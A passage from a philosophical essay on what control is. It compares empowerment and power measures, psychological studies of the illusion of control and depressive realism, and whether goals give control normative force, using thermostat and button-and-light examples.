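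There is some evidence that people care about having options as such. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) connects empowerment with the psychologist Martin Seligman's idea of learned helplessness, described as people learning to avoid situations where their actions have no effect or only random effects. It also cites experiments in which people associated low empowerment with frustration and did better at a control task when they had more empowerment. But people given a task have a goal, so their frustration may have come from failing at the task rather than from having few options.

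### When the options are worthless

Empowerment counts every difference an agent can make, including differences nobody could care about. This matters in an example from *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026), where a person has four possible goals and three turns, and a machine decides which of two control panels will respond.

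The first panel has seven switches unrelated to the goals. On each turn the person can flip one switch or none, which gives 8 options a turn, 8³ = 512 possible histories over three turns, and 9 bits of empowerment. The second panel lets the person reach any of the four goals on any of the three turns, or never, which gives 13 possible histories and about 3.70 bits. A machine that preferred the panel with more empowerment would choose the first, where the person can't reach any of the goals. By analogy, people care whether a room is clean, not where each particle of dust lies.

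Similarly, suppose an electrician has wired the tenant's dial so that 17 gives 21 °C and 21 gives 17 °C. The dial still carries one bit, because each setting still has its own result, but a tenant who trusts the labels gets the wrong temperature every time. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove a similar result for how much an observer could learn about a person's goal from the outcome. In their example, swapping two outcomes leaves this amount at 0.9 bits but reduces the person's chance of success from 90 per cent to zero.

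Asking how much control the tenant thinks she has doesn't help. *Active Inference* (2026), a paper on measuring agency in AI systems, separates objective empowerment, which uses the true effects of an agent's actions, from subjective empowerment, which uses the effects the agent believes they have. With the dial's labels swapped, the tenant scores one bit on both. She would soon learn to turn the dial the other way, and would then have the control indicated by her score. The swapped dial may therefore show only that empowerment measures what is available to an agent who knows how things work. The panel of useless switches is a worse problem for empowerment, because the switches would remain useless however much she learned about them.

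### Counting the goals an agent might have

An account can avoid useless switches by considering the goals an agent could have, not only their current ones. *Toward a theory of social power* (Goldman, 1972) analyses power with two conditionals. Roughly, a person has power over an issue when it would go one way if they wanted it to, and the other way if they wanted that instead. The contented tenant doesn't satisfy the second conditional, because she wouldn't get 22 °C if she wanted it. The sniper satisfies both, although he never wants to alert anyone.

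On their own, the conditionals are too broad, because they also count someone as having power when a helper like Kelley's mind-reading doctor grants all their wishes. The natural fix is to require that people would get their way through something they did because they wanted the result.

Goldman's question has a yes-or-no answer for each issue. Turner, Smith, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, define an amount instead, by averaging over many possible goals. They represent a goal as a reward function R, which assigns a value to every state. For a state s,

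POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over R of [V*(s) − R(s)],

where V*(s) is the most reward, added up over time, that an agent starting in s could obtain if its goal were R. The discount γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and can't do anything about that, and the factor in front keeps the result on the same scale as a single reward.

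In the flat example, suppose each of the eleven temperatures has a random value between 0 and 1 under each possible goal. Someone with the working dial can choose the most valuable temperature and stay there. The highest of eleven random values averages 11/12, or about 0.92. Someone stuck at 19 °C gets an average value of 0.5. The table assumes that the heating never fails.

| | Gets the wanted temperature | Empowerment (bits) | Average over possible goals |
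|---|---|---|---|
| Landlord, working dial, wants 19 °C | always | 3.46 | 0.92 |
| Landlord, jammed at 19 °C or off, wants 19 °C | always | 1 | 0.67 |
| Tenant, locked at 19 °C, wants 19 °C | always | 0 | 0.5 |
| Tenant, locked at 19 °C, wants 22 °C | never | 0 | 0.5 |

Both tenants would get 0.5 even if they controlled nothing. An average of achievable value includes Barry's luck, since even a prisoner will like some of what happens. To isolate control, we would have to subtract that 0.5, which leaves 0.42 for the working dial and 0.17 for the jammed one.

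Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, avoid this by counting goals. For each possible goal they estimate the chance C that the person would attain it if they pursued it, discounted for delay. They raise each chance to a power ζ, add the results and take the logarithm:

power = log₂ Σ Cᶻ, with ζ as the exponent z.

A person who can choose among k goals and be sure of attaining the chosen one has log₂ k bits, so the working dial again gives 3.46 and the locked one 0. The exponent must be greater than 1 because Heitzig and Potham want reliable options to count for more. With an exponent of 1, a choice between two certain outcomes comes to 1 bit, and so does a choice between two coin tosses, each with its own two possible outcomes. With an exponent of 2, which they recommend, the certain outcomes still give 1 bit but the coin tosses give 0.

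Possible-goal accounts also require that adding an unattainable goal leave a person's power unchanged. A tenant who starts wanting 60 °C is then no less powerful than before, and one who stops wanting 22 °C is no more powerful. On these accounts, people therefore don't gain control by changing their wishes to fit the world.

These refinements can change how states rank. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues simulated 1,000 random environments, each with 50 states, eight actions and five outcomes, and ranked the states by empowerment and by a score that rises with Heitzig and Potham's measure. The average agreement between the two rankings was 0.58, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. Every outcome in the simulation was also a possible goal, so useless switches could not have caused the difference.

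Averaging still requires someone to decide which goals are possible and how much weight each should get. Suppose one dial sets a room's temperature from 16 to 20 °C and another from 21 to 25 °C, each with five settings. Which dial gives its owner more control over the temperature depends on how much weight we give to people who like warm rooms. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, concludes more generally that without substantive information about an agent's final goals, we can't always rank its options by power. We can in some cases, such as when one dial has all of another's settings and more.

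### Which kind of account is Dennett's?

If Dennett's "whichever" covers only what A wants now, the landlord with the jammed thermostat has complete control, since he wants 19 °C and can produce it. He would lose some of that control as soon as he wanted 20 °C, although nothing about the boiler would have changed. A landlord with a perfect dial and no preference would be even harder to classify, because there would be no state he wanted the room to be in.

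Dennett's remark that an unmet want reduces control "to that extent" is true on both readings, so it doesn't favor the actual-goal one. If control means being able to produce any normal state one might want, then a state that A does want and can't produce is one case where A lacks control, and the one A will notice. "Whichever" would also be a strange word to choose if Dennett meant a single present wish.

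The best reading probably combines the two. An agent needs some desires, or something like them, to be a controller at all, but how much it controls is better measured by the states it could produce if it wanted them. The extent of its control then doesn't change every time it changes its mind.

### Beliefs

Requiring even a possible goal may be too strict. When the tenant reads 17 °C on a thermometer, she comes to believe that the room is at 17 °C. She didn't aim to believe this, and she couldn't believe that it was 22 °C even if somebody offered her £1,000, though she might lie to get the money. Her belief therefore fails Goldman's test, but many philosophers think that it is up to her in some way that her hunger isn't.

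*Empathic Control?* (Shoemaker, 2022) sets out the case for this view, drawing on Pamela Hieronymi, Angela Smith and T. M. Scanlon. We hold people responsible for contempt, for being amused by a racist joke and for forgetting a friend's birthday. People can't choose any of these at will, but they can reasonably be asked to defend them, because such attitudes are supposed to follow their judgements about reasons. Someone who fears a snake ought to stop fearing it once she sees that it is rubber, whereas thirst isn't supposed to respond to reasons in this way. Hieronymi calls this evaluative control. A person exercises it by settling a question, such as whether the snake is dangerous, and the attitude comes with the answer.

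People in the tenant's position often do have a goal, which is to find out the temperature, and a defender of goals might appeal to it. But any correct answer would have satisfied that goal, so it doesn't explain why she controls this belief in particular. People also form plenty of beliefs about questions they never set out to answer.

The stronger objection is that this is what an engineer would call sensing, not control, because the tenant's belief changes to fit the room, much as the thermostat's reading does. Hieronymi's defender can reply that a sensor doesn't weigh reasons and nobody asks it to justify its reading. That difference shows that the tenant is answerable for her belief, but people can be answerable for what they don't control. Shoemaker cites Gary Watson's example of someone hired to keep order at a dance hall who can't control the crowd. It may still be fair to sack him,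 because he could have turned the job down.

Shoemaker argues that anyone who admits evaluative control should consider a third kind, empathic control, over how we perceive other people. In one of his cases, a host is having so much fun that he doesn't notice that his loud music will keep the neighbour awake. If each new thing we blame people for requires its own kind of control, "control" starts to look like a name for whatever makes blame appropriate. Evaluative control shows that something can be up to us without our aiming at it, but it is weaker evidence that the landlord's power over the heating could exist without any possible aim.

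### Describing control without outcomes

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who wrote the 2022 essay on transmission as TsviBT, wants to understand what determines the direction in which a mind pushes the world. He prefers to talk about control rather than values because he doesn't want to assume at the start that a mind pursues a tidy set of outcomes. So he tries to describe how the parts of a mind affect one another over time, and he says he can't define control.

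Benson-Tilsen gives an example of why a goal may be a poor starting point for defining control. An alchemist keeps his house warm by burning materials that his handbook lists as "high in phlogiston", a substance that doesn't exist. Later he learns about oxidation and goes on burning the same materials under another description. If we had defined his control by the goal of burning phlogiston, we would have to say that he never had any, or that he lost it when he learned about oxidation. But he controlled the warmth of his house throughout. Benson-Tilsen calls this control stability.

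He also separates the force of control from its success. If a thermostat is set to 90 °F and an air conditioner is running in the window, the room still gets hot, but a stronger air conditioner makes the furnace work considerably harder while barely changing the temperature. Someone who looked only at the temperature would miss the effect on the furnace, though ΔP would show it if we measured the gas bill instead.

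The essay probably does not get rid of goals. The alchemist still wants a warm house, and his two ways of describing the fuel count as the same control because of that wish. Benson-Tilsen introduces control as something like what happens when values or drives take effect. Several of the forms he lists, such as delegating a goal to someone else, require a goal or a criterion. He also worries that some of his definitions are too broad, since they imply that a message controls anyone who updates their beliefs on reading it. This is roughly what one would expect if a goal is needed to distinguish control from mere influence.

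### Choosing which differences count

Every measure in this section depends on a choice that the mathematics doesn't determine. To calculate ΔP, we must pick an outcome. An engineer testing for controllability picks the quantities that make up the state, and van der Hoek and colleagues start from a list of variables. To calculate empowerment, we must choose which results count as different. If the dial also had half-degree settings, it would have 20 positions and give 4.32 bits of empowerment. For a visitor who notices only whether a room is cold, comfortable or hot, the same dial gives at most log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. For the neighbour who worries about frozen pipes, the ten heated settings are all alike, so the dial gives 1 bit.

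*Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) adds a "sensor" to the empowerment formula to select "the components the agent seeks to control", because an agent need not care about its entire future state. This selection reintroduces a goal into a measure that was supposed to do without one.

Klyubin and colleagues reply that nobody has to choose what to count, because they count only what the agent's own sensors can detect, and its body determines that. But the measure then leaves out the sniper's effect on the enemy if he is out of earshot of them. He can alert them without ever perceiving that he has, and it would be strange to say that he therefore has no control over whether he alerts them.

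Still, choosing which differences to count isn't the same as wanting one of them. The neighbour asks whether the room is above freezing because she cares about the pipes, but how much the landlord can affect that doesn't depend on whether he wants the pipes to survive or burst. The choice reflects the purpose of whoever is measuring, which may have nothing to do with the agent's.

The choice of how to divide up the temperatures also matters less for some claims than for others. Treating different results as the same can lower empowerment but never raise it. So if turning the locked dial changes nothing, the tenant gets zero bits of empowerment from it however we divide up the temperatures, and we can establish that without considering anyone's interests. The claim that the landlord has control depends more on the division. It is true if we distinguish 19 °C from 22 °C, but false if we distinguish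 only between temperatures below 40 °C and the rest.

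## How people judge who is in control

Suppose the landlord replaces the locked thermostat with a dial that isn't connected to anything. The tenant turns it to 22 °C every morning, and during a sunny fortnight in March the room often reaches 22 °C by the afternoon. The dial makes no difference to the temperature, so its ΔP is zero. If asked how much control she has over the heating, the tenant may well say quite a lot. A tenant who wanted a cool bedroom and turned the same dial down to 16 °C over the same fortnight would probably say it was broken.

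Psychologists study such cases by keeping the effect of a person's actions constant, varying what she wants or how often she gets it, and asking her to rate her control. If her ratings rise when she gets what she wants more often, even though ΔP stays the same, people may mean something by "control" that depends on goals. Or they may mean roughly what ΔP measures and misjudge it.

### A button and a green light

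Lauren Alloy and Lyn Abramson published the four best-known experiments of this kind in 1979. On each trial, a student chose whether to press a button and then saw whether a green light came on. The experimenters decided in advance how much pressing changed the chance of the light, a quantity called ΔP. They then compared ΔP with how much control the student thought she had (*Testing for Depressive Realism in a Clinically Depressed Sample*, 2018). In some conditions, the students also won or lost money depending on the light.

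Alloy and Abramson tested a theory that depressed people underestimate their control. In all four experiments, depressed students were surprisingly accurate in judging how much control they had over a light by pressing a button. The other students overestimated their control when pressing had no effect but the light came on often or they wanted it to come on. They underestimated their control when pressing did have an effect but they didn't want the result.

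These students sometimes underestimated their influence, so exaggeration alone doesn't explain their judgments. They may have been taking credit for good results and denying responsibility for bad ones, a self-serving bias that Alloy and Abramson considered as an explanation.

A student's goals concern how much they want the light to come on, not how often it does. The conditions with money are therefore the most useful ones here, because money can make the same light welcome to one student and unwelcome to another.

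### Intention plus a connection

The psychologist Ellen Langer introduced the term "illusion of control" for the belief that one controls something that one can't. Collins (2016), in *The illusion of the illusion of control*, gives the example of lottery players who would rather pick their own numbers than have random ones, and will even pay to do so. Suzanne Thompson's 1999 summary of the research, *Illusions of Control*, lists the settings in which such beliefs are most likely, including familiar tasks, tasks that involve people personally, and tasks in which people know the desired outcome in advance and concentrate on succeeding.

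Thompson, Wade Armstrong and Craig Thomas had proposed an explanation the year before, which was that people estimate their control with a rule of thumb called the control heuristic. A person concludes that she was in control if she intended the outcome and can see a connection between what she did and what happened. The tenant with the dummy dial meant to warm the room, turned the dial and then felt the room get warmer. The rule doesn't require her to consider how warm the room would have been if she had left the dial alone, which is the other half of ΔP.

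The heuristic could also explain the underestimates. A student who loses money when the light comes on doesn't intend to turn it on, so she may deny having controlled it even though she pressed the button that lit it. By the same reasoning, people should underestimate a sniper's control over whether the enemy hears his shot and a landlord's control over the noise of his boiler.

Calling the rule a heuristic assumes that control is something else, which people use the rule as a shortcut to estimate. But Kearns defines control in nearly the same terms, requiring that a person's wanting a state cause that state and make it probable. If he is right, people who judge control by asking about intention and connection are asking good questions. The tenant would still be wrong about the connection, because nothing links her dial to the boiler.

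### Wanting an outcome changes the evidence

Goals could also affect the ratings by changing what people do during the experiment, and so what they see. Suppose the light comes on in three-quarters of 40 trials whether or not anyone presses the button. A student who presses on half the trials will see about 15 lights with a press and 15 without, and can work out that the button is useless. A student who badly wants the light might press on 38 trials. She will see the light follow her press 28 or 29 times, and will have only two trials to show her whether it comes on without one. If she concludes that the button works, her mistake could come from how she tested it, even if she understands what control is. Collins similarly argues that imperfect information may explain the illusion of control better than bias does.

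A student who was less eager to press every time would then seem to have better judgment without reasoning any better. *Accounting for depressive realism in contingency judgments* offers some support for looking at the trials without a press. In its experiments, with 46 and 60 undergraduates, students in low mood judged more accurately than others only when the choice was between pressing and not pressing.

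Paying people to be accurate might show whether they know better than their ratings suggest. Tang tried this in a thesis, *Depressed and Nondepressed Students*. Students who weren't depressed rated their control more accurately immediately after payment was tied to accuracy, but went back to overestimating it on later tasks. The improvement counts against the view that the high ratings expressed what the students meant by control. However, students offered a reward for accuracy can also infer that the experimenter has a right answer in mind, and they may have adopted the experimenter's meaning only while doing so earned them money.

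### Which results have held up

The idea that depressed people judge their control more accurately, known as depressive realism, has found little support. Moore and Fresco (2012), in *Depressive realism*, combined 75 studies with 7,305 participants and found a difference of only 0.07 standard deviations between depressed people and others. The difference was 0.15 in studies without an objective standard of accuracy and 0.03 in studies with one. The button task has such a standard, the ΔP set by the experimenter, so the smaller figure applies to it. Both groups were too optimistic, by 0.14 standard deviations for depressed people and 0.29 for others, though not all of the studies were about control.

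In *Sadder ≠ Wiser*, Dev, Moore and colleagues (2022) repeated the button task with 246 workers from Amazon's online marketplace for small jobs and 134 students. Participants played 40 rounds in one of three conditions, and in two of these the button had no effect, according to a press release about the study reposted in Disabled World's *Depressive Realism*. Dev and colleagues found no relation between symptoms of depression and illusory control.

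A critic quoted in Jordan News' *Sadder but wiser?* objected that Dev and colleagues had repeated only the second of the four 1979 experiments, which had the least robust findings. That is a fair complaint about depressive realism. Their failure to find depressive realism also isn't evidence against the effect of winning or losing money, because they didn't repeat those conditions.

Studies of patients have found similar results. *Depressive realism and clinical depression* reports that depressed patients sometimes judged their control more accurately than other participants when they had none, but largely because they applied the wrong rule of thumb to less accurate information. In another thesis, Cobbs found that clinically depressed people were no more accurate than anyone else. All the groups seemed to judge their control by how often the reward came. They overestimated their control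 when they had little and underestimated it when they had a lot.

The effect of frequency is better supported. Allan, Siegel and Hannah (2007), who reviewed the research on depressive realism, call it the outcome-density effect: people overestimate how much their actions affect an outcome when it is common. But this effect alone doesn't show that judgements of control depend on goals. A common outcome follows more button presses than a rare one, so a person who counts those coincidences will be misled whether or not she wants the outcome. In the button task, the evidence that wanting the outcome itself affects judgements still depends heavily on the 1979 conditions with money.

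### Steering a dot

More recent experiments use tasks closer to driving a car, in which a person acts continuously and watches the results. According to the comparator model, the feeling of control arises when the brain's prediction of what each command will do matches what the senses report. A mismatch weakens the feeling, and the person's goals play no part. In *Taking credit for success*, Dewey, Seiffert and Carr (2010) had people steer a virtual boat with a joystick. They found support for the model, since random deviations from the joystick's commands lowered people's ratings of control.

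Wen, Yamashita and Asama (2015), in *The Sense of Agency during Continuous Action*, set up a conflict between obeying people's commands and helping them succeed. Seventeen students pressed the left and right keys to steer a moving dot into a square in a corner of the screen as quickly as possible. Each brief press turned the dot by 10 degrees, after a delay of 100, 400 or 700 milliseconds. On half the trials, the computer secretly helped by ignoring any command that would turn the dot away from the square when it was already heading within 90 degrees of it. After each trial, the students rated how much control they had had over the dot on a scale from 1 to 9.

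| Delay | Commands ignored on assisted trials | Effect of help on felt control |
|---|---|---|
| 100 ms | 31.5% | none |
| 400 ms | 43.5% | higher |
| 700 ms | 50.4% | higher |

With a delay of 700 milliseconds, students felt more in control when the computer discarded half of their commands. Only one of them noticed that many commands had no effect on the dot as it moved to the square. Their sense of control didn't depend only on how well they steered, though. With this help and a delay of 400 milliseconds, they steered at least as well as they did without help at 100 milliseconds, but felt less in control.

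Wen and colleagues conclude that when people can't easily match commands to results, they infer from their success, such as the dot reaching the square, that they were in control. A statistical model of the same data supports this conclusion, since help raised the ratings only by improving performance. The model's perfect fit adds little support, because a model with that many paths would have fitted almost any results from this design. Wen and colleagues also acknowledge that they couldn't establish whether performance caused the feeling of control, because they measured both instead of setting either.

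It isn't clear that the students were wrong. The dot responded to fewer of their commands, so in one sense they had less control. But the dot got to the square faster, and on Shepherd's measure of control with respect to a goal, someone who reaches the goal more reliably has more control over reaching it. The best objection is that the computer deserves much of the credit, like the mind-reading doctor who makes your leg kick when you want it to. Once the dot was heading roughly the right way, even a student pressing keys at random would have steered towards the square, because the computer kept only the helpful turns.

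Machine designers have taken an interest in the result. *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency* recommends letting operators run the equipment continuously while automation improves their performance, so that they still feel in control even if the output doesn't entirely reflect what they do. Such an operator might be in much the same position as the tenant with the dummy dial, and her confidence that she was in control would be poor evidence that she was.

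In a second experiment by the same researchers, 20 students steered a dot that obeyed 20, 50, 80 or 100 per cent of their key presses (Wen, Yamashita and Asama, 2015, *The influence of goals on sense of control*). After ten seconds, the students estimated how much the dot had responded to their commands, from 0 to 100 per cent, a question with an exact answer. On some trials they had to get the dot into a small square as often as possible, and on others to keep it near a cross. On the rest they had no goal and pressed keys at will to see whether the keys worked. The researchers told them to ignore how well they were doing.

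The estimates rose steeply with the true percentage, but they were lower when the students were aiming for the square than when they had no goal. Aiming for the cross made no significant difference. The dot followed the students' commands equally well in all three cases, so they must have misjudged it in at least one. The claim that control is relative to goals can't justify the difference, because the question was about how well the dot followed commands.

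Wen and colleagues suggest that a square makes success and failure obvious, and that people who miss it attribute the failure to the keys. This fits the finding that reaching the square more often went with higher estimates. But the students without a goal had nothing to do except test the keys, so they may have had better evidence. The cross should also have distracted students from testing the keys, which counts slightly against this explanation. The evidence is weak because the researchers compared each goal with having no goal, and a significant difference in one comparison but not the other doesn't show that the square and the cross had different effects.

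### Feeling in control after a lucky success

Oishi, Tanaka and Watanabe (2018), in *Feedback of action outcome retrospectively influences sense of agency*, came closer to isolating the effect of success. Participants steered a dot around obstacles to a target that switched unpredictably between white and blue. A trial counted as a success if the target was white when the dot arrived and as a failure if it was blue. Success therefore depended on luck, and the steering was almost identical on successful and failed trials. Participants still said they had been more in control of the dot when they succeeded.

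Oishi and colleagues' participants seem to share the intuition of Shepherd's critics about Becky's lucky basketball shot. Although Shepherd makes control depend on goals, the participants were mistaken on his account, because an unpredictable change of colour adds nothing to an agent's reliability. The participants' ratings would be right only if getting what one wants counted towards control no matter how it came about.

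The effect may persist even when people know the facts. Wen and colleagues describe an experiment by Janet Metcalfe and colleagues in which players used a mouse to touch Xs scrolling down a screen. When some of the Xs they touched failed to explode, the players felt less in control, although the researchers had explicitly told them to care about touching the Xs and not about exploding them. *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?*, a review of how people experience acting with machines, reports that people's ratings of control follow their performance even when they know it is largely due to outside factors.

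People seem to infer from their success that they are in control, and this inference takes some effort. *Attentional control and inferences of agency* (2015) compared two ways of leading people to feel responsible for an outcome, giving them the outcome as a goal and merely bringing it to mind beforehand. In four studies, having to hold other information in memory weakened the effect of having a goal but not the effect of having the outcome in mind.

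Having an outcome in mind can produce a feeling of control without any action. Wen and colleagues describe an experiment by Daniel Wegner in which participants stood still in front of a mirror while a helper behind them stretched out her arms and made a series of hand movements. Participants who heard the instructions for each movement in advance reported some control over the helper's hands, though they had no particular wish for the hands to move. People who want an outcome usually have it in mind, so expecting the outcome may explain part of the apparent effect of wanting it.

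### A different meaning or a mistake?

Much of this evidence suggests that people misjudge how much control they have. The clearest case is someone who claims control over a light when her button does nothing. She is wrong according to ΔP, empowerment and most definitions that mention goals. If the light comes on when she wants it to, Barry would call that luck, Goldman would point out that it would have come on even if she had wanted it to stay dark, and Kearns would say that her wanting it didn't cause it. Her rating could be defended only if control meant getting what one wants. That definition is too crude to capture the ordinary concept, since it would put anyone who wants the sun to rise in control of the sunrise.

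When a button does work, it is harder to tell, because a person might reasonably think that it gives more control to someone with one goal than to someone with another. A fixed-record experiment could separate the explanations. Every participant would watch the same recording of 40 trials, in which a computer tells a player when to press the button:

- The player presses on 30 trials, and the light comes on in 24 of them.
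- The player doesn't press on the other 10, and the light never comes on.

The experimenter tells half the viewers that the player wins money whenever the light is on, and the other half that the player wins when it is off. Each viewer then rates how much control the button gives the player over the light. The viewers all see the same recording and have no money at stake, so their ratings can't differ because some of them tested the button badly or hoped for a particular result.

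| | Player wants the light on | Player wants the light off |
|---|---|---|
| ΔP | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Success rate if free to choose | 0.8 (always press) | 1.0 (never press) |
| Wanted outcomes in the recording | 24 of 40 | 16 of 40 |

If viewers use "control" to mean something like ΔP and read the recording correctly, they should give both players the same rating. If they mean something like Shepherd's success rate, they should give the player who wants the light off a higher rating. A higher rating for the player who wants the light on would suggest that viewers are counting welcome outcomes, as Cobbs's participants seemed to do.

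People who count welcome outcomes could still be either making a mistake or using the crude concept. To find out which, the experimenter should also ask how often the light would come on with a press and without one, as Alloy and Abramson did. If the viewers who gave higher ratings also think the button was more effective, they have misread the recording. If their estimates match everyone else's, the experimenter can show them both versions side by side and ask whether one player had more control. People who made a mistake will probably now say that the players had equal control, much as people accept that two lines are equal after measuring them. People who mean something else by "control" should still say that one player had more, although some people may say so only out of stubbornness.

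The design can also test whose goals matter. Suppose the viewers also bet on the light, and half of them bet against the player. If their ratings follow the player's winnings, that would suggest that people judge control by the goals of the person who has it. If the ratings follow the viewer's own bet, viewers might be thinking wishfully, or they might be speaking relative to their own goals, like the neighbour and the doctor who disagree about whether the heating is under control. To tell these apart, the experimenter could ask each viewer whether someone who made the opposite bet and gave the opposite rating is mistaken. A wishful thinker will say yes, but someone who takes control to be relative to the speaker's goals should say that both ratings can be right.

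## Whether goals give control its normative force

When the landlord tells a neighbour that the heating is under control, he may mean that it works well, or that he sees no reason to adjust it. The tenant who tells the council that the landlord controls the heating probably means that he is accountable for it. People draw these conclusions from talk of control whichever definition they have in mind. Whether the conclusions depend on anyone's goals is a separate question.

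Attributing control to an agent can have three kinds of normative force. It may imply a standard for judging how well the controller is doing. It may imply that the controller has a reason to act. It may also imply that other people have a claim on the controller and can blame him, demand repairs or ask for money. Goals are the obvious candidate for the standard. Philosophers have argued for decades about whether goals also provide reasons, and people often blame one another for things that nobody had as a goal.

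A normative reason is a consideration that counts for or against doing something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2008) distinguishes it from a motivating reason, which explains why somebody did what they did. A standard can apply to someone without giving them a reason to meet it. In *Have We Reason to Do as Rationality Requires?*, Broome (2005) gives the example of a convention that requires people to shake hands with the right hand. Anyone who offers the left acts incorrectly by that convention. Broome allows that every requirement is normative in this weak sense, but he reserves the word for a stronger one, in which a source of requirements is normative if, necessarily, whenever it requires you to do something, you have a reason to do it.

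### Three arguments for depending on goals

The argument from reversal starts from the fact that one person's success can be another's failure.

1. The heating keeps the flat within half a degree of 19 °C on 95 days in 100.
2. This is success relative to the landlord's goal of 19 °C and failure relative to the tenant's goal of 22 °C.
3. The boiler, the dial and the temperatures are the same either way.
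4. So whether the heating succeeds depends on a goal.

A definition by the philosopher Nicholas Rescher allows a similar reversal. Winning (2019), in *The Mechanistic and Normative Structure of Agency*, quotes Rescher's 1969 distinction between positive control, the power to assure a desired result, and negative control, the power to prevent an undesired one. In Rescher's example, a reservoir empties through one pipe with two valves, each operated by a different person. Either person can stop the flow alone, but both must open their valves to let water through. During a drought, when nobody wants the reservoir to drain, each person has full control over the outflow. Once the farmers downstream want water, each has only partial control, even though the valves are the same.

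But we can describe the valves without mentioning what anyone wants. Each person can stop the flow, and neither can guarantee it. The farmers' wishes affect which of these facts is worth reporting, but not whether either is true.

The argument from reversal also doesn't show that the standard has to be a goal, only that success is relative to some standard. Suppose the lease requires 21 °C, and both the landlord and the tenant have forgotten the clause. The heating is failing by the terms of the lease, though nobody now has the goal of 21 °C. Whoever drafted the clause presumably had some goal, but the standard stays at 21 °C whatever the drafter wants today.

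The phrase "out of control" might supply one.

1. If something is out of control, it isn't going as it should.
2. Nothing can fail to go as it should without a standard for how it should go.
3. That standard is somebody's goal.
4. So whether something is out of control depends on somebody's goal.

The first premise is not always true. If a parked car's handbrake slips and the empty car rolls down a hill and stops, undamaged, in its owner's garage, it has gone exactly where the owner would have driven it, but it was out of control all the way down. Here "out of control" only means that nobody was able to steer.

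Biological cases are a problem for the third premise. A tumour's cells divide out of control even in a wild deer that no human has ever seen, and the deer has no goals about its cells. Winning objects to Rescher's word "desired" for a similar reason. Biologists find control in the nervous system, in cells and even in molecules, where there may be no agent whose desires are relevant.

Winning proposes instead that some controllers set their own standard by sorting their inputs into categories and linking each category to an output. Even a light switch does this. From the switch's "perspective", which in his technical sense doesn't require a mind, the appropriate time for the light to come on is when the switch is in the on position. He admits that this standard is extremely limited and may have no significance beyond the switch.

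It is also a poor standard for "out of control", because it stops applying when the device breaks, which is when people most need it. Winning holds that a switch that stops working no longer sets the standard, so only an outside observer can call it faulty. If a digital thermostat malfunctions and runs the boiler all night, we need a standard that still applies. The landlord's goal provides one, but so does the manufacturer's specification.

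Rescher's story of a wartime navigator is a better case for the third premise. The navigator, the only survivor in his aircraft, works the controls to find out what they do. Rescher says that he is "in control of" the aircraft, because whatever it does is a response to his settings, but that he doesn't yet "have control over" it, because he can't make it do what he wants. Anyone watching from the ground would say that the aircraft was out of control, and only because its movements don't match his purposes. So a goal sometimes supplies the standard for calling something "out of control", although the deer's tumour suggests that a biological function can supply it too.

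The argument from value is about why control matters.

1. An agent has reason to value control only as a means to her ends.
2. A means has no value to someone who has none of the ends it serves.
3. So control matters to an agent only relative to her ends.

This explains why the tenant would pay for a working dial in her own flat and not for one in a flat she will never visit. But if "ends" covers only what she wants now, the first premise is too narrow, because a dial could be worth having in case she wants a different temperature next year. T. M. Scanlon has pointed out that choice can also matter apart from its results. A man may want to choose his wife's anniversary present himself, even if a friend would choose something she liked more, because the present is supposed to express his feelings. He may resent relatives who choose a career for him, however well they choose, because it implies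 that he can't run his own life.

Someone could reply that expressing one's feelings and being treated as competent are ends too. That saves the first premise but makes it nearly trivial, since anything a person values about control would then count as an end. The argument also doesn't show that the controller's ends are the ones that matter. Passengers have reason to care whether their pilot is in control even if the pilot has stopped caring whether she lives.

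### A poisoner in full control

If control is valuable as a means, it may be worth no more than the end it serves. Suppose a man is slowly killing his aunt by putting arsenic in her tea. He measures each dose, watches her symptoms and adjusts the next dose so that her doctor keeps suspecting a stomach complaint. He has a goal, a plan, feedback and a high success rate, so he qualifies as a controller as well as almost any example in the literature. Kant wrote in 1785 that a doctor's instructions for curing a man and a poisoner's for killing him are of equal worth, so far as each perfectly achieves its purpose.

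By the standard his goal sets, giving his aunt tomorrow's dose is correct and forgetting it would be a mistake. It doesn't seem to follow that he has a reason to give it to her. He may have a reason of another kind, such as debts that her money would pay. But if he is rich, she has left everything to charity, and he simply has the goal of killing her, most people would say that nothing counts in favour of the dose. They don't think his goal is a small reason that her life outweighs.

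If they are right, then control relative to a goal, like shaking hands, has a standard of correctness but no built-in reason to meet it. The landlord's case looks different only because there is usually some reason to heat a flat.

### Reasons that come from desires

Some philosophers would say that the poisoner does have a reason. According to the Humean theory of reasons, a person has a reason to do something only if it would serve one of their desires, and that desire is the source of the reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that scholars disagree about whether Hume held the theory.

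Bernard Williams is the best-known defender of a view of this kind. He thought that a reason must be able to explain what somebody does, and that a consideration isn't a reason for a man if sound deliberation from his existing motivations could never lead him to act on it. As Harrison and Craig (1998) describe the view in *Internal and external reasons*, the requirements of justice give someone a reason to act only if he wants to be just. The same goes for prudence, so a man who doesn't care about his distant future has no reason to give it the same importance as next week.

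Mark Schroeder has a simpler case for the Humean theory. Ronnie loves dancing and Bradley can't stand it. There will be dancing at tonight's party, which is a reason for Ronnie to go but not for Bradley. The natural explanation is that they like different things. Schroeder suggests that if desires explain some reasons, it is worth asking whether they explain all of them.

On the theory stated above, having a reason requires a desire, but not every desire has to provide a reason, so the poisoner may not have one. Schroeder holds that every desire does provide a reason, and he accepts some odd results. For example, he holds that you have a reason to eat your car because it contains more than your daily requirement of iron. He thinks we deny this because the reason is so weak that mentioning it would mislead people. He also denies that a reason's weight depends on the strength of the desire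 behind it. So he can say that the poisoner's reason for giving the next dose is very weak, like the reason for eating the car, however much the man wants his aunt dead.

This reply is hard to refute, but it makes the connection between control and reasons less interesting. If every desire provides some reason to serve it, then a controller who wants a result always has some reason to bring it about. We would learn almost nothing from that about what the controller should do.

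The reasons the poisoner has to stop are a bigger problem for the theory. If nothing he wants would be served by sparing his aunt, the theory implies that he has no reason to spare her. The encyclopedia presents this as a conflict between three claims:

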